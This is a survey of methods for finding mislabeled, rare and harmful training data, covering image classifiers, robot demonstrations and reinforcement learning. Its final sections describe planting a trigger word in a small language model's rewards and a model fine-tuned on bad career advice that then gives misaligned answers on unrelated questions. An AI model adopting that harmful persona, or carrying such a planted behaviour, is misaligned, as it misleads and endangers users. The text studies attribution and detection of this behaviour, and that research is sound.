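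Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, use groups smaller than classes. For each training example *i*, they estimate its average effect on every group in the validation set, τ(g)ᵢ, where positive means helpful. They then combine the effects as

Aᵢ = Σ exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ exp(ℓ_g),

where ℓ_g is the model's average loss on group *g* and the sums run over all groups. If the loss is 0.2 on tabbies and 1.2 on hairless dogs, the weights are 27% and 73%, no matter how rare hairless dogs are. Jain and colleagues remove every example with a negative total and retrain.

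One test of the method used photos of faces labeled "young" or "old", in which young women and old men were overrepresented. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 56.7% to 75.6%. The method had to remove about 10,000 photos, while balancing the groups meant removing 30,000. Many of the photos in the most harmful categories had wrong labels, so the method found errors as well as imbalances.

The method needs a group label for every validation example and, typically, 100 trained models. A version that infers the groups from the influence estimates did equally well on the face images, with 76.0%, but it can't find a group that is missing from the validation set. The weighting also makes correct validation labels more important. If annotators reversed the labels of a whole group, a model that classifies the group correctly will have a high measured loss on it, and the formula will give those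 wrong labels the most weight.

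## Methods that separate rare examples from wrong ones

Clean validation data takes a lot of work to collect and can miss rare groups. It takes less work to add a second measurement on which rare and wrong examples differ. The rest of the pet collection contradicts the mislabeled tabby's label but not the hairless dog's, and most of the methods below test for signs of that contradiction.

There may be no signs that distinguish rare examples from wrong ones where data is scarce. George and colleagues note that when a region has only a few examples and their labels differ, a rare example looks just like an error.

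### Forgetting during training on a second half

Maini and colleagues train a model on one half of the data, continue on the other half and record what it forgets:

1. Split the training set at random into two equal halves, A and B.
2. Train a model on A until it predicts every recorded label in A, including the wrong ones.
3. Continue training the same model on B alone.
4. After each epoch, check the model's predictions on A.
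5. For each example in A, record the epoch after which the model never again predicts its recorded label.

This number is the second-split forgetting time, and a low value suggests a wrong label. Suppose both pet photos are in A. Half B has thousands of tabbies labeled "cat", which push the model toward "cat" on the mislabeled tabby. Nothing in B resembles the hairless dog, so the model's answer on that photo changes slowly. Complex examples have other members of their group in B, so the model hardly forgets them.

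Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with many more parameters than examples. They assume that A contains one mislabeled and one rare example, that B contains neither, and that different groups have perpendicular features. At some point in the second stage, the model has probably forgotten the mislabeled example but not the rare one. With unlimited training, the solution depends only on B, and the model forgets both.

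On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, forgetting time detected the errors with an AUROC of 0.94. Maini and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.90 for measures from the first half, but their detailed results include one that did slightly better than forgetting time. They also report results for CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
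|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch at which the model learns the example | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 |
| Share of first-half epochs with a correct prediction | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| Average probability of the recorded label, first half | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 |
| Learning and forgetting ranks combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 |

Forgetting time alone is not clearly the best detector. Combining it with learning time worked best on all three datasets, which suggests that the two measure different things.

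One experiment trained a model on a mixture of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photos, with 10% of the labels wrong in each. The model learned many correctly labeled photos as slowly as mislabeled ones, but forgetting time separated the two groups well. To test rare examples, Maini and colleagues grouped CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 photos. Learning time depended strongly on subclass size, while forgetting time hardly did. But even the smallest subclass had about 16 photos in each half of the data, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to the only photo of its kind. The evidence for such cases comes from simulated data, where the model forgot rare examples slowly.

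When the data contained errors, removing the examples that the model forgot first improved test accuracy. Removing large numbers of the examples it learned last lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, probably because many of them were rare and useful.

Early forgetting doesn't prove that a label is wrong. A model trained to tell horses from airplanes quickly forgot horses against blue skies and airplanes on green backgrounds. Their labels were correct, but typical photos in B had taught the model to associate sky with airplanes and grass with horses. The model could also forget the hairless dog quickly if the dog's features resemble a cat's, because cats in B would push the model toward the wrong answer. The proof rules this out by assuming that groups have perpendicular features.

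The method can also mistake a mislabeled example for a rare one. If the only sphynx is labeled "dog", B has no sphynxes to contradict the label, so the model would probably forget the photo slowly, as it would a correctly labeled rare one. The score also depends on the learning rate in the second stage, because the model forgets nothing if the rate is very low and may forget everything if it is very high.

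### Disagreement between models

Horváth and colleagues compare several models instead. They train three small networks on the noisy data for 20 epochs, and each network ranks all the examples by loss, from near 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. If r̄ is an example's average rank, its two scores are

DR-IS = average of (rank − r̄)²

TRV = r̄(1 − r̄).

DR-IS stands for disagreement-regularized importance sampling, and TRV for total rank variance. For both scores, a high value is a reason to keep the example.

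| Photo | Ranks from three models | DR-IS | TRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled tabby | 0.97, 0.98, 0.96 | 0.00007 | 0.03 |
| Dog that looks a little like a cat | 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.042 | 0.25 |
| Error that one model finds plausible | 0.95, 0.95, 0.35 | 0.080 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary tabby | 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.00007 | 0.03 |

The mislabeled tabby is hard for all the models and the ordinary tabby is easy for all of them, so both photos get low scores. The borderline dog gets high scores because it is hard for some models and easy for others. The third photo, which is also an error, shows why TRV usually works better than DR-IS for pruning. A single model whose result differs from the rest gives this photo the highest DR-IS score in the table, but its TRV score is still lower than the borderline dog's. Errors like this one account for about two thirds of the extra errors that DR-IS kept.

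Using ranks instead of raw losses is essential. If three models have losses of 8, 10 and 12 on an example, the losses vary a lot even though all three are very high. Horváth and colleagues selected a quarter of a dataset in which 25% of the labels were wrong. When they selected by the variance of the losses, 53% of the selected labels were wrong, compared with 7% when they used the variance of the ranks.

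The next table shows test accuracy after pruning. The Food-101 models trained on half the data, and the others on a quarter.

| Training labels | Random | DR-IS | TRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 87.8% | 87.3% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% wrong at random | 81.8% | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 25% wrong, on photos with large gradients | 74.7% | 81.9% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-10, human majority vote, 9% wrong | 83.4% | 84.3% | 86.5% |
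| CIFAR-10, human, worst of three answers, 40% wrong | 62.3% | 71.4% | 66.8% |
| Food-101, original | 82.7% | 82.9% | 81.4% |

In the main experiments with artificial errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, TRV beat random pruning by 3.8 to 11.3 percentage points, and DR-IS beat it by 1.7 to 9.4. Horváth and colleagues also correctly predicted that TRV would beat random pruning on both sets of human labels.

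DR-IS did not separate out the suspicious examples in Food-101, which has no clear group of errors to remove. The half it selected contained them at the same rate as the full dataset.

More seriously, a rare example also scores low if it is hard for every model. If all three networks misclassify the hairless dog as a cat, its ranks will be close to those of the mislabeled tabby, and filtering by either score will discard it. Training more networks would only confirm that they agree. DR-IS and TRV therefore separate wrong examples from borderline ones, on which models disagree, but not reliably from rare ones. The accuracy gains don't show whether rare examples are kept, because losing a singleton barely changes the average.

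DR-IS can also guide importance sampling. Training then uses examples on which the networks agree completely about 11 times less often than ordinary training does, but gives them 11 times the weight. On the noisier human labels, this raised final accuracy from 63.7% to 76.1%, close to the 77.0% that ordinary training reached at its best epoch. The final model reproduced 33% of the wrong labels, compared with 86% after ordinary training. However, the less frequent sampling that may prevent a model from memorizing wrong labels may also prevent it from learning rare but correctly labeled examples, such as the hairless dog.

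The networks must also rank the examples before memorizing the wrong labels. In a test with eight networks and 25% wrong labels, 3.4% of the labels in the selected quarter were wrong when the networks ranked the examples after 10 epochs, and 20.9% were wrong when they ranked them after 30.

### How predictions change during training

Following one model over time can also provide a second measurement. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced AUM, the score that Horváth and colleagues used to find easy examples. The margin is the model's raw output for the recorded label minus its highest raw output for any other label, and AUM is the average margin over the epochs. Training on the mislabeled tabby raises the model's "dog" output for that image, but training on thousands of other tabbies raises its "cat" output, so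 the margin stays negative for a long time.

To set a cutoff for AUM, Pleiss and colleagues create labels that they know are wrong. With *c* classes and *N* examples, they move *N*/(*c* + 1) random examples into an extra, fake class. For the pet collection, this would mean giving about 3,333 of the 10,000 photos a third label. The fake class has no pattern to learn, so the model can fit its members only by memorizing them. They then flag every example with its original label whose AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile for the fake class. To check the examples that were in the fake class, they repeat the run with different examples in it.

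On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, removing the flagged photos lowered test error from 43.3% to 12.5%. Removing exactly the mislabeled photos would have lowered it to 9.7%. On a set of web photos with unknown label errors, the method removed 17.8% of the data and lowered test error from 21.4% to 19.8%.

The fake class works poorly for detecting systematic errors. If 40% of birds have the label "dog", the model learns to give birds a "dog" probability of about 40%, far more than it gives the fake class, so many of these errors have margins above the cutoff. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with such errors, cleaning lowered test error from 43.7% to 41.3%.

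Pleiss and colleagues want the method to keep hard but correct examples, such as photos of an uncommon dog breed. Their evidence is that test error on CIFAR-100 was lowest when they removed about as many photos as the cutoff suggested. But a model may have to memorize the only photo of a hairless dog to fit it, just as it memorizes the members of the fake class. The photo could then fall below the cutoff and be removed without visibly affecting average accuracy.

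*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta et al., 2020) maps each example by confidence and variability. Confidence is the average probability the model gives the recorded label across training epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, ambiguous ones have high variability, and hard ones are low on both. Many of the hard examples had wrong labels.

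The hard group was still useful for training. The table shows results for RoBERTa-large trained on parts of WinoGrande, a collection of commonsense puzzles. The last column gives results on a separately written set of similar puzzles.

| Training data | WinoGrande | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Hardest third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

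Annotators had checked WinoGrande's labels carefully, so its hardest third probably contained fewer errors than usual. But on SNLI, where many of the hard examples were mislabeled, a model trained on the hardest third also did slightly better than one trained on a random third (91.8% accuracy compared with 91.3%). Deleting all the hardest examples would therefore remove useful ones along with errors.

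Variability measures how much the probability a model assigns to an example's label changes across epochs. It separates errors from examples on which the model's predictions fluctuate, but a rare example that the model gets wrong in every epoch has the same low variability and low average probability as an error. Long training can also give errors high variability, because the probability of a wrong label rises from near 0 to near 1 as the model memorizes it.

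DUAL combines the two coordinates into one number. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, calculate

(1 − p̄) × s

over a short window of epochs, where p̄ is the average probability of the recorded label and s is its standard deviation. They then average the result over all windows in the early part of training. An example with p̄ = 0.3 and s = 0.2 scores 0.14. One that changes just as much but is already easier, with p̄ = 0.8, scores 0.04. A mislabeled example with p̄ = 0.03 and s = 0.01 scores about 0.01.

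The first factor favors examples that the model hasn't learned yet but is likely to start learning soon, so the score can identify them before training finishes. On the CIFAR datasets, this cut pruning time to 15% of what earlier methods took. But choosing the highest scores failed when most of the data was cut. With a tenth of CIFAR-10 kept, it gave 55.0% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for random selection. Cho and colleagues reached 87.1% by sampling examples with probabilities that depended on the score but favored easier examples as the cut grew. These results are for clean data, but they also report improvements over earlier methods when some labels are wrong.

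DUAL can fail in two ways. If the model never changes its answer on the photo of the hairless dog, s is close to zero and the photo gets a low score, however difficult it is. If the model starts to memorize a wrong label during the scoring period, s rises while p̄ is still low, so the mislabeled example can get a high score.

Another approach is to wait for the model to learn an example reliably. In *Late Stopping*, Yuan and colleagues record when a model first predicts an example's recorded label for several epochs in a row. They keep the examples that pass this test, discard those the model learns slowest, and start again with a new model. In their test on CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, 96.4% of the 15,000 slowest photos were mislabeled. About 540 were correctly labeled, compared with about 3,650 of the 15,000 photos with the highest loss. Unlike the other methods, this one depends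 on long training, which gives the model time to learn hard examples. It can't catch mislabeled examples that the model learns early.

### A reference model trained on other data

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, compare the model with another one trained on held-out data. Their score, RHO-LOSS, is

current model's loss − reference model's loss.

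The reference loss estimates how much of the difficulty would remain even after learning from other data. Some plausible values for the pet photos are:

| Photo | Current loss | Reference loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tabby, already learned | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Ordinary dog, not yet learned | 1.50 | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| Mislabeled tabby | 3.00 | 3.20 | −0.20 |
| Hairless dog | 3.00 | 2.80 | 0.20 |

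The formula comes from asking which example would most reduce the loss on the held-out data. By Bayes' rule, the information an example gives about the held-out labels equals the information those labels give about the example. We can therefore measure how much the held-out data would lower the loss on each candidate instead of training on each one. An exact calculation would use a model trained on both the current and the held-out data, but Mindermann and colleagues use a small model trained only on the held-out data. In a test on handwritten digits, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with that of an approximation that needs much more compute.

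At each training step, the method draws a large random batch and trains on the tenth with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, this gave a final accuracy of 91%, compared with 85% for ordinary training and 28% for choosing the examples with the highest losses. On Clothing-1M, a million web photos with many wrong labels, the method took two epochs to match the best accuracy that ordinary training reached in 50. The reference model had trained on only a tenth of the same noisy data.

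In avoiding errors, RHO-LOSS also passes over some rare examples. It deliberately gives unusual examples low priority because they have little effect on the average held-out loss. To test this, Mindermann and colleagues removed 94% of the photos from 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. RHO-LOSS then chose somewhat fewer photos from those small classes than ordinary training did, while selection by loss or gradient norm chose more.

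Mindermann and colleagues suggest using a held-out set without the biases of the training data. If it included a few hairless dogs, the reference loss on the hairless dog photo might fall from 2.80 to 0.50, which would raise the photo's score to 2.50. The mislabeled tabby would still score low. The new photos help because they supply information that the training data lacks. But if the held-out labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, the reference model will predict those errors too, and examples that contain them will get higher scores.

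How the score is used also matters. When Horváth and colleagues used it for importance sampling on CIFAR-10, training went worse than ordinary training in every setting they tried, including clean data. In most settings, the results varied widely between runs. They note that these results don't apply to the original method, which selects examples from large batches without reweighting them.

### Keeping examples that help correct others

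Prune4ReL, Park and colleagues' pruning method, looks for a small set of examples from which a relabeling method can correct as many labels as possible, without identifying which examples are wrong. Relabeling methods of this kind train the model to give the same answer for an image and altered copies of it. The altered copies of a mislabeled tabby can look much like those of other tabbies, so the model learns to give them all the same answer and corrects the label.

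A wrong label is more likely to be corrected when the photo has similar neighbors on which the model is confident. For each photo in the full dataset, Prune4ReL adds up the model's confidence on its neighbors in the chosen set, weighted by similarity. It then applies the function tanh, which rises quickly at first and then levels off, to each sum and adds up the results. Searching every possible set for the highest total would take too long, so the algorithm adds one photo at a time, ranking each candidate by how much adding it would raise that photo's own tanh value.

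Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.9 on three nearly identical tabbies. The first one chosen adds tanh(0.9) = 0.72, the second adds 0.23 and the third adds 0.04. A hairless dog with a confidence of 0.5 and no similar photos in the set would add 0.46, so the algorithm would choose it before the second tabby. Unlike the other scores here, the formula therefore favors rare examples once the algorithm has chosen some common ones.

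Park and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with real label errors and one with artificial errors. Models trained on subsets selected with it were up to 9.1% more accurate than models trained on subsets from eight competing methods when all the models used relabeling, and up to 21.6% more accurate when the competing models used ordinary training.

The method depends on neighboring examples belonging to the same class, which its supporting theory assumes. If the hairless dog's nearest neighbors are cats, relabeling could change its correct label to "cat". The method would correct the sphynx labeled "dog" only if the features it shares with ordinary cats are strong enough.

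### Tests on real labeling errors

Researchers have tested most of these methods on random label errors. The 2024 benchmark by George and colleagues was an early attempt at a broader comparison. It covered text and tabular data, with both random errors and errors from hand-written labeling rules, and used the same features and kind of model for every detector. George and colleagues point out that all detectors of this type rely on the model behaving differently on right and wrong labels.

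More recent results suggest that how methods rank on artificial label errors may not predict how they rank on human errors. Horváth and colleagues ran two experiments on CIFAR-10 with about 40% of the labels wrong, keeping a quarter of the dataset each time. In one, they changed the labels of the photos with the largest gradients. TRV gave 80.3% accuracy, and keeping the easiest photos by AUM gave 76.8%. In the other, the errors were made by people, and TRV gave 66.8% while AUM gave 76.9%.

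The reversal occurred because TRV was worse at separating errors from correct labels when the labels came from people. A score used to choose which examples to keep should rank errors low, so its AUROC for detecting errors should also be low. TRV's was 0.18 when 25% of labels were artificially wrong, but 0.41 on the noisier human labels, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. People often mislabel photos that look like another class, and some of the networks probably found those labels plausible too, which moved the errors into the middle of the ranking, the part TRV keeps.

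*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for finding label errors on a different task, in which models draw a box around each object in an image and name it. The researchers had people re-annotate four widely used datasets, with at least 11 answers for the class of each object, and compared the results with the original labels. Methods that had worked well on artificial errors struggled to find most of the real errors without also raising many false alarms.

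The real errors were mostly of a different kind. In the part of the COCO dataset that they checked, Penquitt and colleagues counted 16,219 objects with no box, 7,736 with a badly placed box and only 254 with the wrong class. Many of the objects with no box were small, partly hidden or crowded together, so errors were again most common on difficult cases. Counting only larger objects on which annotators clearly agreed reduced the totals to 2,685 with no box, 3,497 with a badly placed box and 98 with the wrong class.

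A score for training examples can't flag an object that nobody labeled, because that object isn't a training example. Experts who checked samples of the images found that 4% to 12% of objects, depending on the dataset, were still unlabeled in the new annotations. If a detector found one of these objects, this benchmark would count it as a false alarm.

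## Robot demonstrations and reinforcement learning, where one record mixes good and bad steps

A robot demonstration contains a long series of actions, so one recording can include both good and bad ones, whereas a photo in the pet collection has only one label, which is either right or wrong.

In imitation learning, a person guides a robot through a task, and the recording becomes training data. Each step pairs what the robot observed, *s*, with the action the person chose, *a*. The model that controls the robot, called the policy, learns to predict *a* from *s*, much as a classifier predicts a label from a photo. But several actions may work at a given step, and whether the recorded one was a good choice often depends on what happens later, so it isn't a correct label in the same sense.

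Suppose an operator is demonstrating how a robot should put a cup on a shelf. The operator knocks the cup over, sets it upright, pauses and then puts it on the shelf. Copying the mistake would do harm, and copying the pause would waste time. But the demonstration may also be the only example in the data of what to do with a fallen cup, and it includes that example only because of the mistake. A single score for the whole recording averages the useful steps with the harmful ones.

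Earlier scores also rated whole demonstrations. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, Cao and Sadigh (2021) combined a measure of whether the robot could physically carry out a demonstration with one based on its return, the total reward it earned. They adjusted the return for the starting point because a car that starts one step from its goal earns more than one that starts far away, even though the policy needs both demonstrations.

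### How CUPID scores a demonstration

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, score a demonstration by its effect on how often the trained policy succeeds. This can differ from its effect on the loss, because a policy can predict most actions well and still fail through one bad step. The method has four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Let it attempt the task many times, and give each run a return of 1 for success or −1 for failure.
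3. Use influence functions to estimate how extra weight on each demonstration step would change the log probability of each action in each run.
4. Multiply these influences by the run's return and add them up.

As a formula, the score of a demonstration ξ is

Ψ(ξ) = E[ R(τ)/H × Σ Σ I((s′, a′), (s, a)) ],

where E is an average over runs τ, R(τ) is the run's return and H is the number of steps in the demonstration. The sums cover every step (s′, a′) of the run and every step (s, a) of the demonstration, and I is the influence from step 3. A positive score means that more weight on the demonstration should raise the expected return. The formula needs no model of the robot's surroundings, because training changes the probabilities of the policy's actions but not how the world responds to them.

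This example shows how the score might come out for the cup demonstration, simplified to three steps, with one successful run and one failed run. The influences are invented.

| Demonstration step | Influence on successful run | Influence on failed run | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the cup | +2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Knocking it over | 0 | +4 | −2.0 |
| Setting it upright | +5 | 0 | +2.5 |

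Each contribution is half the difference between the two influences, because the formula averages over two runs. The demonstration's score is the average of these contributions, 0.33. A demonstration with no mistakes and nothing new to teach would get the same score if every step contributed 0.33.

The return has a similar problem because it applies to a whole run. The failed run also began with a good reach, which halves the reaching step's credit. Such errors tend to cancel out over many runs, but the scores are noisy when there are only a few.

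The policies in most of the experiments generate actions by gradually removing random noise, which makes log probabilities hard to compute. Agia and colleagues first used the training loss as a substitute, but this worked poorly. They then used the size of the network's noise prediction, which doesn't compare the prediction with a correct answer. The scores they tested are therefore a looser approximation than the formula suggests.

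The scores have two uses. Filtering removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations from a training set, and selection adds the highest-scoring ones from a new batch.

### Demonstrations that look clean and demonstrations that help

In simulation, Agia and colleagues scored demonstrations of varying quality from the RoboMimic benchmark, using 100 runs per task. For lifting an object, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance, but for a harder task called Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. Curation helped most on Transport, a two-armed task, where combining CUPID with a measure of how clean the demonstrations looked produced a better policy than the benchmark's published one, using less than a third of the 300 demonstrations.

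DemInf, an earlier method, scores demonstrations without running the policy. It gives higher scores to varied demonstrations in which the actions are predictable from the observations. Its selections had the highest quality according to RoboMimic's labels, but policies trained on CUPID's selections performed as well or better.

Three experiments with a real robot arm show when selecting clean-looking data is a mistake. Each used 25 runs for scoring and 25 for testing, so one test run accounts for 4 percentage points.

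In the rope-tying task, the lower-quality demonstrations varied in speed and included retries and recoveries. CUPID improved the success rate by an average of 38%, and adding the measure of cleanness helped further. This suggests that the lower-quality demonstrations did more harm than good overall, but the experiment doesn't show whether the recoveries alone would have helped.

In one task, a robot had to move a box under a shelf. It slid the box in 80 demonstrations, and in 40 it first picked the box up and moved it. Changing how the weight was distributed inside the box then made sliding unreliable. A policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the box and always failed. CUPID gave negative scores to the demonstrations behind those failures, and policies retrained using its scores succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. DemInf and the combined score rated the more varied pick-up demonstrations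 as low quality, so their policies kept sliding the box.

The robot had to pull a book out horizontally if nothing was on top of it and vertically otherwise. Most demonstrations with a white background showed the horizontal pull, so the policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white. CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84% by removing many of those demonstrations, which were correct but too numerous.

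*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended CUPID's approach to a billion-parameter model that learns many tasks together. On six real-robot tasks, training on all the demonstrations gave a success rate of 60.0%. Training on two thirds of them gave 68.0% when the researchers chose the demonstrations by influence, 50.0% at random and 47.3% by quality labels. The gain from influence over using all the data was 12 more successes in 150 trials.

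Quality labels can still be informative. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) selected RoboMimic demonstrations by comparing a pretrained policy's errors on them with its errors on target demonstrations. Of the selected demonstrations, 76% had the top quality rating, compared with 30% of a random selection. The success rate was 58.2% with the paper's selection and 40.9% with the random one.

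Agia and colleagues list several limits of CUPID. The scores can have high variance with few runs. In their simulations, the rankings settled after 25 to 50 runs on the two simpler tasks and 50 to 100 on Transport. The method doesn't determine how many demonstrations to keep, and it ignores interactions between them, so it can keep several that teach the same thing. Scoring a full dataset also takes about as much computation as training the policy.

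### A follow-up that compares single steps

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, replace the runs with a small validation set of successful demonstrations. Their method, QoQ, gives each training step the score

max g(s′, a′) · g(s, a),

where g is the gradient of the action's log probability, scaled to length 1, and the maximum is over all validation steps (s′, a′). It then averages the scores over each demonstration. They use the maximum because a validation step that shows the robot placing an object may reveal nothing about whether a reaching movement is good. An average over all validation steps would include many such irrelevant comparisons.

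In a simulated task with 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations, QoQ's policy succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method. For grasping a real banana, the figures were 86.7% and 56.7%. These tests resemble searches for randomly changed labels, because many of the recordings showed outright failures. Lee and colleagues also kept as many demonstrations as there were successful ones, a number that somebody with unlabeled data wouldn't know.

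QoQ did worse in a test by Jeong and colleagues that had no such clear division. They selected 450 demonstrations from a pool of 4,500 that showed other tasks, to help a policy learn ten new tasks. The policy succeeded 29.8% of the time with QoQ's selection, 30.9% with a random selection and 35.3% with the selection from their own method. When they repeated the selection with a different random seed, the Jaccard index between each method's first and second selections was only 0.40 to 0.55 for QoQ and similar methods. It was 0.90 for their own method, which doesn't train a model on the candidates.

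### When the model produces its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives rewards, trains on its attempts and tries again. Training uses a failed attempt to make its actions less likely, so the failure isn't a wrong label. Whether an update makes an action more or less likely depends on the sign of the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the model's usual result. The equivalent of a mislabeled example is a step whose advantage has the wrong sign.

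*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a dot product of gradients to find harmful steps. The target increases when the policy makes actions with positive estimated advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. In a small grid game, the steps with the most harmful scores included good moves with negative estimated advantages and bad moves with positive ones. The researchers confirmed many of these estimation errors by playing on from the same positions many times. Removing harmful steps before each update cut the number of training rounds needed to match ordinary training by 20% to 67%, depending on the task.

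The target uses advantages from the same batch as the steps it scores, so it contains the same errors. Hu and colleagues argue that the combined signal is still reliable. But, as with validation labels, an error shared by most of the similar steps could make the wrong steps look helpful.

A step also affects what data the policy collects next. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how removing one step would affect training, including later updates and later attempts. In a lunar landing game, some steps that steadied the lander looked harmful within one round but helped over several. Across six tasks, filtering with these longer-range scores reduced the number of attempts needed by an average of 43%. The scores still only weakly predict what retraining would do. On two simulated robots, their rank correlation with the measured effects was about 0.2, compared with 0.06 and 0.14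 for TracIn.

### BehaviorTrace: looking for the attempts that taught a behavior

A score that improves training may not be able to find the attempts responsible for a particular behavior. Finding them matters when reinforcement learning produces unwanted behavior in a language model, such as emergent misalignment. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace to test attribution on a behavior with a known cause.

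A language model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". It was first trained on ten supervised examples of the association, then on 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200 of those steps, about half the responses, chosen at random, were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should find the responses that received the bonus. In an earlier, closely matched setup, removing those responses and retraining reduced the frequency of the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of random responses had no effect.

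In GRPO, the training method, the model writes several responses to each prompt, here four. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0 give advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, as do rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

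Nautiyal first gave all the responses in a training step the same score, based on the step's combined gradient. The table shows the share of top-ranked responses that had received the bonus.

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the behavior's gradient | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Length of the gradient alone | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Chance | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

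Comparing cosine similarity with gradient length, which uses no information about the behavior, undermines its apparent success. The bonus made rewards within a group unequal, so the steps that contained it tended to have larger gradients. Among the early steps with nonzero gradients, every method performed at about chance. None could have done much better, because responses with and without the bonus shared a score.

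Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response. The training logs didn't include the original text, so this test used new responses from a saved copy of each model. It measured whether a score ranked responses containing "QZXBT" above others in the same group, which is easier than finding the responses that taught the behavior.

Even here, a simple measure of fluency, the average log probability of the response's words, did at least as well as the gradient scores. In one run its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the main gradient score. By that stage 82% to 93% of responses contained the word, so a response without it had a low probability under the model.

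After a correction for fluency, the gradient's direction had AUROCs of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, and its length had AUROCs of 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. When Nautiyal generated new responses from the second model, direction's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, no longer clearly better than chance. One run with one set of responses could therefore have supported either conclusion.

The experiment covers one small model, one training method and one planted word, so it doesn't show that attribution must fail in reinforcement learning. But a method that does no better than gradient length or fluency hasn't located the cause of a behavior.

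### Steps, segments and whole recordings

The most informative unit to score isn't always the best unit to remove. QoQ scores single steps but keeps or discards whole demonstrations. When Lee and colleagues selected the highest-scoring steps instead, the success rate on the banana task fell. In preliminary tests, this approach had selected too many grasping steps and left out much of the reaching. Ranking steps individually ignores redundancy, as does ranking photos by Shapley value.

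Hu and colleagues removed single steps, and training improved. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning collects complete new attempts in the next round, so a gap in the data doesn't last. A fixed set of demonstrations gets no new data to fill such gaps.

BehaviorTrace also gave its most consistent result at a finer scale, when Nautiyal took the gradient for "QZXBT" alone and compared it with a target built from places where the word occurred in real responses. The cosine similarities were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 in the three runs. In a whole response, the gradients of all the other words can hide this signal. The context also mattered, because the similarities were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11 with a target that put the word at the start of a reply. It is unclear whether this method would work for a behavior such as flattery, which can be spread over an entire response.

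Selecting segments of demonstrations is a possible compromise for robots. In the simulated task, successful and failed demonstrations began with the same reaching movement, so Lee and colleagues cut that movement from QoQ's validation set by hand. But they still selected whole training demonstrations, and they list being unable to keep only the good segments as a limitation. None of these robot experiments tested removing a bad step, such as the knock in the cup example, while keeping the recovery that follows it.

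## Finding planted data that makes language models misbehave

BehaviorTrace searched for the source of a single made-up word, but planted data can change a language model's behavior much more widely. In 2025, researchers found that a model fine-tuned on insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on wrong medical advice can cause it too, while harmless versions of the same datasets have no comparable effect. One proposed explanation is that the model already contains something like a harmful persona, and strengthening it is an easy way to fit the bad answers.

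Emergent misalignment is a useful test for training data attribution because researchers know which examples are bad and can retrain the model without them. The bad behavior also appears on subjects that the training data never mentions, so a search for similar wording may not find its source.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 career questions, each paired with a wrong or unsafe answer. They then asked the model 44 other questions, ten times each. Some were about everyday problems or the model's view of humans, and others described emergencies, such as a child who may have swallowed a battery. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 9 for how well it fitted human values, and answers rated below 3 counted as misaligned. More than 95% of the answers were aligned before fine-tuning, but about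 45% were misaligned afterward.

### Four targets for a score

To trace a behavior with influence functions, we need a number φ that rises as the behavior becomes more likely. The influence of training example *j* on it is then

influence = −g_φ · H⁻¹gⱼ,

which is the earlier formula with the gradient of φ in place of the gradient of a test loss. A high score now marks a suspect example.

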